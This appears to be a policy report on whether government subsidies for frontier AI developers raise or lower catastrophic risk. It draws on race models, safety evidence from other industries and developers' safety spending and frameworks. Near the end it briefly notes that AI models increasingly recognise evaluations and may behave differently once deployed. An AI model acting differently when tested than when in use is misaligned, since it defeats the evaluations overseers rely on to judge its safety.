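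Even support that pays only for safety can raise the risk of disaster in this model. In one example with low enmity, both countries hold back from using the most powerful version they can build if each use carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, they use it at every stage of the race. Safety research that lowers the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. When enmity is high, countries already use dangerous versions, so making them safer is more likely to help.

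### More firms or better-funded firms?

Adding firms and giving each firm more resources can have opposite effects on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so this AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

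Giving each firm more resources also always speeds up arrival, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms, each expects to gain from building the AI, and extra resources can make the outcome safer. Beyond a critical number, building it has a negative expected value, but firms still race because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway, and extra resources raise the risk. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Dziuda teaches, reported that she recommended considering limits on the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of a government subsidizing five teams so that they will compete.

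### Three labs in a hurry

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the effect of rivalry. The model runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its compute to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. Labs learn about safety over time, which makes every later model less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B and one lab also wins a prize worth 3B. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5.

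| | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

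Under the common rule, all labs use the research share that maximizes their joint profit. That share is 0.06%, which is close to a halt in research, but capability still advances because each lab's compute doubles every six months.

A month's delay reduces the labs' combined value by about 0.25%, because profits arrive later. As a group, they accept the delay if it lowers the accumulated risk by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab accepts it only for a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Most of the difference, 7.5 points, comes from the contest, because a lab that waits alone loses some of its chance at the prize, whereas if all wait together, one of them still wins it. Another 0.5 points come from what Gan calls the hazard externality, the part of the disaster externality that falls on other labs. With three labs, each counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds.

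The contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other. Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, and removing only the hazard externality lowers it to 33%. The contest matters less if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe in a race, the hazard externality accounted for slightly more than half of the gap between racing and the common rule.

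The effect of adding a fourth lab depends on how Gan models risk. In the table, the labs share a fixed amount of risk, so with a fourth lab each counts only a quarter of the risk it adds, rather than a third, and all of them speed up. If the new lab brings its own risk, the others can slow down a little, but total risk still rose in the cases Gan tested because a catastrophe could start in one more place.

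Support that raises the value of winning also makes catastrophe more likely. Tripling the prize raises the chance of catastrophe to 81%, while cutting it to a third lowers the chance to 49%. Since only the ratio of the prize to B matters, the equations imply that tripling B would also lower the chance to 49%. A government contract for the first lab to finish would therefore speed up the race, but giving every lab contracts of lasting value would slow it, because each lab would have more to lose.

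Requiring more safety work still leaves a high risk of catastrophe if labs keep racing. If every lab must give 25% of its compute to safety, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on research to the same safety requirement brings the chance to 4.1%, compared with 5.8% under the common rule and the usual 5% of compute for safety. For the same reason, the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that sets no limit on speed, does not slow the race in Gan's model.

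Restraint by one lab also does little to reduce the risk. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

Fully shared research, by contrast, would slow labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could use research to get ahead and improve its chance of winning the prize. Each lab's work would also speed up every lab equally, which would remove the hazard externality. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Even so, public money for open research may cause less racing at home than the same money for private research.

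These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and worked out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The benefit of delay also depends on the assumption that labs keep learning about safety even when they slow down. Without that learning, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

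Gan's game holds safety effort fixed, so it models speed and cannot show whether competition reduces safety spending. Labs in the game also earn no revenue from customers during the period, so they lose no income when they move compute from customers to research. A lab that depends on customer revenue to pay for its chips would probably respond less strongly to competition.

### Can shared danger make developers slow down?

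Gan's labs choose one research share at the start and cannot respond to each other. In Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can respond to each other, and the result depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

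The boundaries between these cases are hazard rates of (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of a racing firm's speed, α is the rate at which a racing firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which a racing rival's progress lowers it. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

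If public money speeds up shared safety research, it could make restraint possible at much lower levels of danger. Patient finance could also help, because a firm that cares more about later profits has more reason to avoid a disaster. But a leader already far ahead of safety research keeps racing even when the danger is high, because waiting for the research to catch up would take too long.

Secrecy makes restraint less likely, because a firm whose rival sees its progress only after a delay can race in secret and build a lasting lead before the rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to what a rival does later. Developers release models repeatedly and watch one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide until the last stage of a race.

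Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about shared danger. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and whoever deploys first takes almost everything. A player that waits suffers the same catastrophe if its rival deploys, so the severity of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision and deters no one. Greater severity even widens the range of cases in which players deploy despite an expected loss.

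The disagreement is over whether a developer can make itself safer by slowing down. A developer with a clear lead can, because for a while nobody else has a model as dangerous as its own, but slowing down does little to protect either of two developers about to launch in the same week. A subsidy that closes the gap between the leader and a rival could therefore remove the conditions under which shared danger leads developers to slow down.

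In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues examined when self-interest would lead two countries to stop developing superintelligence. Each country chooses once whether to race or pause. A country that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. If a country races and wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table applies their formulas to two hostile countries that gain nothing from each other's success, and expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning.

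| Stable outcome | Countries are equal | One country is well ahead (88% likely to win if both pause) |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Cost below 1.6 | Cost below 1.4 |
| Only the country behind races | Never | Cost from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Either both race or both pause | Cost from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Cost above 8.9 | Cost above 3.6 |

If a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good and one country has a clear lead, the only stable outcome is for both countries to pause. Evenly matched countries might also pause, but both will race if each expects the other to. Subsidies that help the second country catch up would therefore replace a secure pause with one that depends on trust. If a catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good, the same subsidies could help, because the country behind would otherwise race alone.

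The boundaries fall when losing matters less, so a mutual pause becomes easier to reach if both countries expect to share the benefits. The model leaves out partial restraint and countries' responses to each other over time. It also treats each country as one player, although a government may find it hard to make its companies pause.

### A new champion that is far behind

These models suggest that a champion that is far behind has little effect on the leaders' safety at first. In Armstrong's model, when teams know everyone's skill, only the second-place team puts pressure on the leader. In Gan's contest, a lab that arrives two years after three equal leaders has about a 5% chance of winning the prize, and it hardly changes what a leader gains by arriving a month earlier.

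The newcomer can still cause harm if its models are dangerous enough, and the subsidy's effect can change as the newcomer catches up. Stafford's model suggests that the most dangerous stage comes when a hostile competitor is good enough to win by taking a risk but not to win safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where people played a race game, players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often. A government that funds a champion halfway to the frontier may therefore get a worse result than one that funds it less or more.

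### A subsidized near-rival

Support for a company just behind the leader is harder to judge. Armstrong's model implies that the leader cuts its precautions in proportion to the lead it loses. Stafford's implies that a rival that was taking risks out of desperation may become more careful once it draws level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a smaller gap can even help the leader to slow down. When the danger is intermediate, their equations imply that a leader whose technology is level with safety research holds back only if its rival can catch up soon, because otherwise waiting gives up too large a lead.

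Which effect is stronger depends on what the two companies do once they are level. A close race can be safe if they can see each other's progress and each believes the other will hold back. Otherwise, a narrower lead seems unlikely to increase testing. Competing American developers sell to the same customers and have no agreement to limit their speed, so subsidizing the second-placed company seems more likely to shorten tests than lengthen them. The case for helping a rival catch up is stronger between hostile governments, because a desperate loser might take much larger risks, but these governments also trust each other least.

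### One national project or several?

A government could avoid adding competitors by putting all its support into one project, either by merging existing labs or building a public one. Merging would end the contest among domestic labs. With one lab and no foreign rival, Gan's equations give the same slow pace as the common rule, because the lab has nobody to beat and bears all the risk that several labs would have shared. A single project could also pool safety findings that companies now keep to themselves, and a government could halt it with one order.

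A public project that leaves the private labs in place adds a competitor, but it need not make the race worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to be more careful. These benefits depend on the project staying cautious when it falls behind, which may be difficult if the government created it to beat another country.

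Concentration can also speed up development. If three equal labs pooled their compute and still gave half of it to capability research, Gan's equations imply that they would finish in about 12.5 months instead of 18. They would have no domestic competitor to race, but a foreign rival could give them a reason to keep up that pace. A race between two national projects resembles Gan's race between two labs, which is safer than a race among three, but each project would have far more compute than a single lab.

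Having several domestic labs has other advantages. A government can compare their safety results and move its support away from the worst, whereas a single project may become too important to criticize. If one lab's approach to safety fails in testing, another may have a better one. These benefits are largest when labs publish their safety findings, but they don't remove the pressure to launch first.

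The effect on safety could depend on how other countries respond. Supporters of a single project can argue that a large enough lead would persuade other countries to give up, and that two projects could agree on limits more easily than ten companies. But a capable and hostile rival might gamble instead, or build its own national project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition would push people and AI systems toward capability work and leave less time to make each generation of models safe. A race between the United States and China would also make it much harder for them to cooperate on safety research, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

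A national project would probably be more secretive than companies that sell their models, especially if the military were involved. Other governments then couldn't see how far it had advanced or whether it had slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay in seeing what rivals are doing makes restraint harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger. A government that wanted its rivals to wait would therefore have to let them see that its own project was waiting too.

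## Did money, protection or rivalry change safety in other industries?

A subsidy can give a company more money, protect it from the consequences of failure and intensify its competition with rivals, all at once. Models of races predict whether each effect improves or worsens safety, but not how large it is in practice. Researchers have been able to study these effects separately in older industries, because airlines, factories and mines have enough accidents to count.

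### Do richer companies have fewer accidents?

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. Good data on airlines' safety spending did not exist, so Rose tested whether an airline's operating margin (roughly its profit as a share of revenue) predicted its accident rate the following year. Rose controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and anything that changed for all airlines in a given year.

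Airlines with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is imprecise, and by the usual statistical standard it could just be zero. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The link came mostly from smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear link. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, may watch them more closely. The study's main weakness is that profits did not change at random, so something else could have reduced both profit and safety.

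In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, management researcher Peter Madsen found that airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to his university, BYU. Airlines close to their profit goal had more accidents, perhaps because a small cut in safety spending could be enough for them to reach it. If so, money that lifts a company from far below its profit goal to just short of it could make the company less careful.

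Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, came closer to an experiment. They matched government injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of their parent companies. They looked for events unrelated to safety that changed how much cash some companies had, and compared injuries at the affected workplaces with injuries at similar ones elsewhere. The table shows the estimated effect of extra cash flow worth about 15% of a company's assets.

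| Event | Companies it affected | Fall in injuries from extra cash | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% | Estimate becomes statistically uncertain when the comparison is within industries |
| The credit freeze of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
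| Large swings in the oil price | Oil producers that also owned other businesses | 8.4% | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 companies |

The actual events were much smaller than the table's standard amount. The tax holiday, for example, reduced injuries by only 2% or 3% at the affected workplaces. Still, the three tests have different weaknesses but found effects in the same direction, and in two of them the effect was stronger at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation is that safety work is slow to produce returns and its benefits are hard to demonstrate, so it is easy to cut when cash is short. They also found that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, which is why both studies measure injuries or accidents instead.

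Extra money can also come with a reason to hurry. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used short-term swings in world metal prices to study safety at American metal mines. When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more cash, but each hour spent on safety instead of production also loses it more revenue. Price rises substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules, while shocks that raised only a mine's cash flow lowered injury rates.

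The mining result matters for the design of subsidies because a flat grant is like the extra cash, while help that makes each sale more valuable is like the higher metal price. But these price rises were temporary, so mines had a reason to dig as fast as they could before prices fell. A permanent subsidy might cause less of a rush.

### What happens when the state absorbs the losses?

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a bank owes its lenders 100 and can choose between two sets of loans. The safe set will pay back 105. The risky set is equally likely to pay back 130 or 60, an average of 95. The bank's owners would make 5 from the safe set but an average of 15 from the risky one, because they keep 30 if it succeeds and lose nothing beyond the bank itself if it fails. Lenders who expected the bank to choose the risky set would refuse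 to lend, because they would get back less than 100 on average even if they took everything it paid. With a state guarantee they get their 100 either way, so they have no reason to refuse.

However, a guarantee can also make a bank more careful. It lets the bank borrow cheaply, which raises its future profits, and the owners would lose those profits if the bank failed. Economists call the value of these future profits the bank's franchise value. In the example, the owners prefer the safe loans once the franchise value is above 20.

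Germany's public banks provided a test of which effect is stronger. They had state guarantees, which private banks complained to the European Commission were illegal aid. In July 2001 Germany agreed to end the guarantees after a transition that lasted until July 2005. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, followed all 452 members of the savings banks' association and nearly 88,000 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the average borrower scored 7.7% higher on a measure of financial health, the average loan was 17.5% smaller, and borrowers paid interest rates 0.88 percentage points higher. Borrower quality improved most at the banks that had lent to the weakest customers. A comparison group of other German banks did not change in this way, so Gropp and colleagues concluded that the guarantees had caused substantial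 moral hazard.

But Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, found the reverse at the Landesbanken, the larger regional banks that lost their guarantees at the same time. Compared with other banks, the Landesbanken lent to riskier companies after 2001 and charged them lower interest rates. Risk increased most at the banks that expected the biggest drop in their credit ratings. Fischer and colleagues blame the four-year transition. The Landesbanken lost franchise value immediately because they knew that borrowing would become expensive, but they could still issue guaranteed bonds to lenders who had no reason to monitor them. They also became more active sponsors of separate investment vehicles, which bought mortgage-backed and similar securities almost entirely with short-term debt.

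Körner and Schnabel, in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, disagree with Gropp and colleagues about the savings banks. They found that costs spread from the Landesbanken to the savings banks, which then took more risk rather than less. This makes the German evidence for moral hazard much weaker than the first study suggests. The clearest lesson may be that announcing the end of a guarantee years in advance can remove a company's reason to be careful before its lenders have a reason to check on it again.

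### What happens when inspectors look away?

A government can also protect a company by not enforcing the rules. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, compared worker deaths at publicly traded Chinese companies in mining, metals, chemicals and construction. Their data cover 1,475 company-years and 1,332 deaths between 2008 and 2013. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a government post of at least that rank.

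Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other companies. After Fisman and Wang allowed for differences such as size, industry and province, the death rate at connected companies was still two to three times the rate at the others. The gap also appeared within single companies when a connected executive arrived or left.

The pattern of enforcement suggests this happened because connections helped companies avoid costly precautions before a death, but not punishment afterward. Among companies whose connections changed during the period, newspapers reported major safety violations in 4.6% of the years when a company had neither a connection nor a death, and in none of the years when it had a connection but no death. In years with deaths, the rate was about 16% with or without a connection. Connected companies' share prices also fell by about 8% more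 than those of other companies in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, perhaps because investors expected the protection to end.

In 2005, Chinese provinces began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred local officials from promotion if they missed their safety targets. In provinces that introduced the rules during the study period, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at the others. Connected companies also received fewer pollution fines after the rules came in, which suggests that some of them used their influence to evade environmental rules instead.

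The main weakness is that neither the connections nor the new rules were assigned at random. A company planning dangerous work might hire a former mayor because it expected trouble, although its share price should then have fallen less after an accident, and connected companies' prices fell more. The count of violations also depends on newspaper reports, and with so few cases the difference in years without deaths could be due to chance. State ownership did not consistently predict deaths, and controlling for it did not change the result. Personal ties to officials seem to have been more dangerous than government shareholdings, which is relevant to governments considering stakes in AI developers.

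### Did competition with Airbus cause the 737 MAX crashes?

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. The following summer American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus jets, and Boeing decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

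The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how a faulty sensor on each flight triggered MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought it.

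The committee's staff investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. They found "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo, as quoted in The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that this pressure led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the program on schedule. Roll Call's *House committee* (2020) adds that managers installed "countdown clocks" to remind workers of deadlines.

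The clearest link between rivalry and a particular safety decision is in pilot training for Boeing's 737 MAX. Airlines that already flew older 737s could save money if their pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training, which gave Boeing an advantage over Airbus. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. It therefore had a strong reason to play down MCAS, and pilots' manuals left it out. In a January 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

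Competition explains other failures less well. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time although the plane carried two, so saving on parts can't explain the choice. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, according to Roll Call. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Some Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf also failed to tell the agency about possible safety problems, Axios reports. A stricter regulator could have caught the fault no matter how rushed Boeing was.

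The House committee concluded that no single failure caused the crashes. Democratic staff wrote its report and could not test what Boeing would have done with a weaker rival. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and an incomplete maintenance log. They did not list commercial rivalry, partly because accident investigators usually stop at technical and operational causes, while the committee also asked why managers made their decisions.

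Two comparisons suggest that rivalry alone is not enough to cause a disaster. Airbus faced the same competition, and its A320neo had no comparable crashes. Rose found no increase in accident risk after the 1978 deregulation of US airlines let them compete on fares and routes. Competition seems to have done so much damage at Boeing because the regulator relied heavily on the company it was supposed to check. The link to subsidies is also indirect. European launch aid helped make Airbus a strong rival, but an equally good unsubsidized competitor would have put the same pressure on Boeing.

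The threat of large losses didn't prevent the mistake either. The worldwide grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by avoiding simulator training. But a potential loss only makes a company careful if the company expects it, and managers under deadline pressure may underestimate the risk of an unlikely failure.

### How did COVID-19 vaccines stay safe in a subsidized race?

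In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which committed more than $10 billion to COVID-19 vaccines that year. The companies developing them faced several pressures that could be expected to weaken safety. Moderna received almost $2.5 billion for development and its first 100 million doses. A federal declaration under a 2005 law protected the companies from most lawsuits over injuries. Several companies were racing each other, and President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November election.

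The government saved time mainly by taking financial risks. It paid companies to build factories and make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so a failed trial would waste money without endangering patients. The companies still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers each. Under Pfizer's $1.95 billion contract, the government would pay for 100 million doses only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized or approved the vaccine.

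The FDA wanted trials to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose. This requirement made authorization before the election very unlikely, and the White House held up the guidance, but the agency published the requirement anyway in October. Pfizer had promising results by 9 November but did not apply until 20 November, when it had enough safety data. AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's trials stopped for weeks while experts investigated illnesses in volunteers. AstraZeneca never received American authorization, although the government had promised it up to $1.2 billion.

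Russia was in the same race, but it approved a vaccine before a large trial had begun. In August 2020 its government registered a state institute's vaccine, Sputnik V, after trials in just 76 people. Sputnik V later appeared to work well in a large trial, but nobody could have known that when Russia approved it.

This is one case, and the American requirements did not protect every part of the process. Workers at a Baltimore factory where the government was paying to reserve capacity contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, enough for up to 15 million doses. Quality checks caught the error before the doses reached patients. Still, the case shows that generous funding, legal protection and intense rivalry can coexist with careful testing when a regulator can refuse to let any competitor launch. The FDA required every company to wait for two months of data, so none fell behind a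 domestic rival by waiting.

### How far do these findings apply to AI?

The findings about money depend on large numbers of accidents. Rose's data covered nearly 1,000 accidents, about 120 of them fatal, and still gave only rough estimates for the fatal ones. Only a few companies develop frontier AI models, and the worst disasters people fear from them have never happened. Nobody can therefore test in this way whether a better-funded developer is less likely to cause one. Researchers can count smaller failures instead, but the count partly depends on who reports them. Rose warned that safety-conscious airlines may report more of their incidents, which would make them look more dangerous.

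Small failures may also have different causes from large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and Cohn and Wardlaw cite it as an example of what cost-cutting can do. The refinery's rate of ordinary injuries, such as falls and cuts, had been declining in the years before, so managers who watched that rate could believe the plant was becoming safer while its equipment wore out. An AI developer could also reduce its models' everyday errors without learning whether its next model was dangerous.

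The effect of extra money on safety also depends on who suffers the harm. Workers in dangerous jobs demand higher pay, and passengers can choose another airline, so companies in these industries bear part of the cost of their accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated, very roughly, that an injury costs an American company about $99,000. Such a company has a reason to invest in safety as soon as it can afford to. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders, so I expect extra cash to do less to prevent one than it did to protect factory workers.

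Even for ordinary safety, the benefit of money depends on the company. Leading AI developers that can raise billions from investors look more like Rose's large airlines, whose safety did not clearly depend on profit, than like the small ones. Support might improve safety more at a developer short of cash. If the support also makes launching first more valuable, the result from the mines suggests that rushing could harm safety more than the money helps it.

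The findings about protection probably apply better to AI, because weak enforcement makes precautions easier to skip in any industry. But in China, deaths led to inspections of companies that had previously escaped them, and officials could adjust their rules as the numbers came in. That kind of correction would come too late for an AI catastrophe that affected millions of people.

The vaccine program avoided this problem by testing before release, though even very large trials miss rare dangers. If 15,000 vaccinated people show no case of a side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 1 in 5,000. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a rare clotting disorder that American regulators recognized after six cases in nearly seven million doses. They could then pause its use. AI developers can withdraw a model from their own servers, but they can't recall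 one that they have published for download or that someone has stolen. Regulators also knew in 2020 what a vaccine trial should measure, whereas researchers still disagree about which tests for dangerous abilities in AI models would be enough. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently once it is in use.

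## What does the record of AI developers show?

The best evidence on whether subsidies erode spending on AI safety would come from comparing how that spending changed at a developer after it received a subsidy with how it changed at a similar developer that received none. Suppose safety's share of the budget falls from 8% to 7% at the subsidized developer and from 8% to 5% at the other. The comparison would suggest that the subsidy prevented a larger fall, although the subsidized developer's record alone would make the subsidy look harmful.

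No published study appears to have compared safety spending at AI developers with and without government support. Few developers disclose what they spend on safety, and those that do started too recently to show a trend. Most large developers have also had some help or business from a government, which leaves few unsupported companies for comparison. Support often arrives while a developer is growing quickly, and that growth would change its safety budget even without the support.

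South Korea's program may offer the best chance to test whether subsidies reduce safety spending. Fifteen teams applied in 2025 and the government chose five, so a researcher could compare the weakest winners with the strongest losers, which were probably similar beforehand. Sabrina Howell used this method in *Financing Innovation* (2017) to study US Energy Department grants, and found that an early grant roughly doubled a small company's chance of raising venture capital. With only five winners, the Korean result would be imprecise, and the comparison would require records of safety spending that the teams may not keep.

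### What developers disclose about safety spending

The most specific public figure is still Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. Research that AI systems carried out themselves used about 12%, according to EconoTimes. The 6% depends on what Anthropic counts as safety, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

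The 6% also excludes the compute used to serve customers, so it can't be applied to Anthropic's total compute bill. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, about a 90-fold increase when annualized. If research compute has grown even 17-fold, 6% of it is now more than all the research compute Anthropic had in 2023. The amount of safety compute has therefore almost certainly risen, but its share could have risen or fallen. Investors and customers paid for most of this growth, so it is weak evidence about the effect of subsidies.

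In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, and Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI may have spent more on safety elsewhere in the company. But it had raised billions of dollars by then, so a general shortage of money doesn't explain why this team didn't get the compute it was promised.

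Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, which it had to make before selling shares to the public, is of limited use for measuring its safety spending. American accounting rules require a company to report its research spending, but not to separate safety from the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, listed ten main findings from the filing, which cover revenue, cash and compute commitments but no safety budget. By his count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A company with that much cash is unlikely to skip a safety test because it can't afford one, so a grant would probably add little to its safety work.

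Outsiders find it hard to check such matters even when a developer gives them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was studying research speed rather than safety budgets, but a detailed account of compute use could also help a rival. Competition may therefore lead developers to withhold some of the evidence needed to judge its effects.

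Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that each company log all its computing jobs, with the chip-hours and purpose of each, and publish how much went to capability research. They argued that auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. With that accuracy, auditors could detect a large shift away from capability research, but perhaps not a change in a safety share that is only about 6%.

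### Do state-backed developers score worse on safety?

Safety ratings cover more companies than spending figures do. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades that independent experts had given to eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba's cloud division a D−.

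Z.ai and DeepSeek make the most natural comparison. Z.ai had raised money from several Chinese cities' investment funds, while DeepSeek had relied on its founder's hedge fund. Z.ai scored only slightly higher. But Z.ai answered the institute's survey and DeepSeek did not, so Z.ai may have gained points for openness alone. The United States had also put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which made it harder for the company to buy chips.

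Safety grades vary widely among American companies with similar government business. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and their grades that December ranged from C+ to D. These contracts pay for work, so they are not subsidies in the usual sense, and they were small compared with the companies' budgets. Still, differences in management or in the founders' views seem to affect these grades more than government money on this scale does.

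A comparison between American and Chinese developers would be even less informative. The countries have different disclosure laws and customs, the Chinese companies have less compute, and several of them publish models for anyone to download, which rules out some safeguards. Governments also choose which companies to support. If they choose ones that are already careful, or ones desperate to catch up, the grades will reflect that choice as well as the effect of the money.

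The grades also measure published policies and test results more than spending. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to recognize tests, which makes good test results less reliable.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Bengio and colleagues reported that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these frameworks, developers set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Most such risk management is still voluntary. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each said in their frameworks that what they do may depend on other developers.

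OpenAI wrote when announcing its April 2025 framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework lets it do so only if it has confirmed the facts, announces the change, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may change.

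Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is less specific. The company's adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". DeepMind reasoned that some safeguards do little for society unless everyone with an equally capable model uses them.

In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time magazine reported that it commits the company to delay development only if Anthropic is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief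 science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly.

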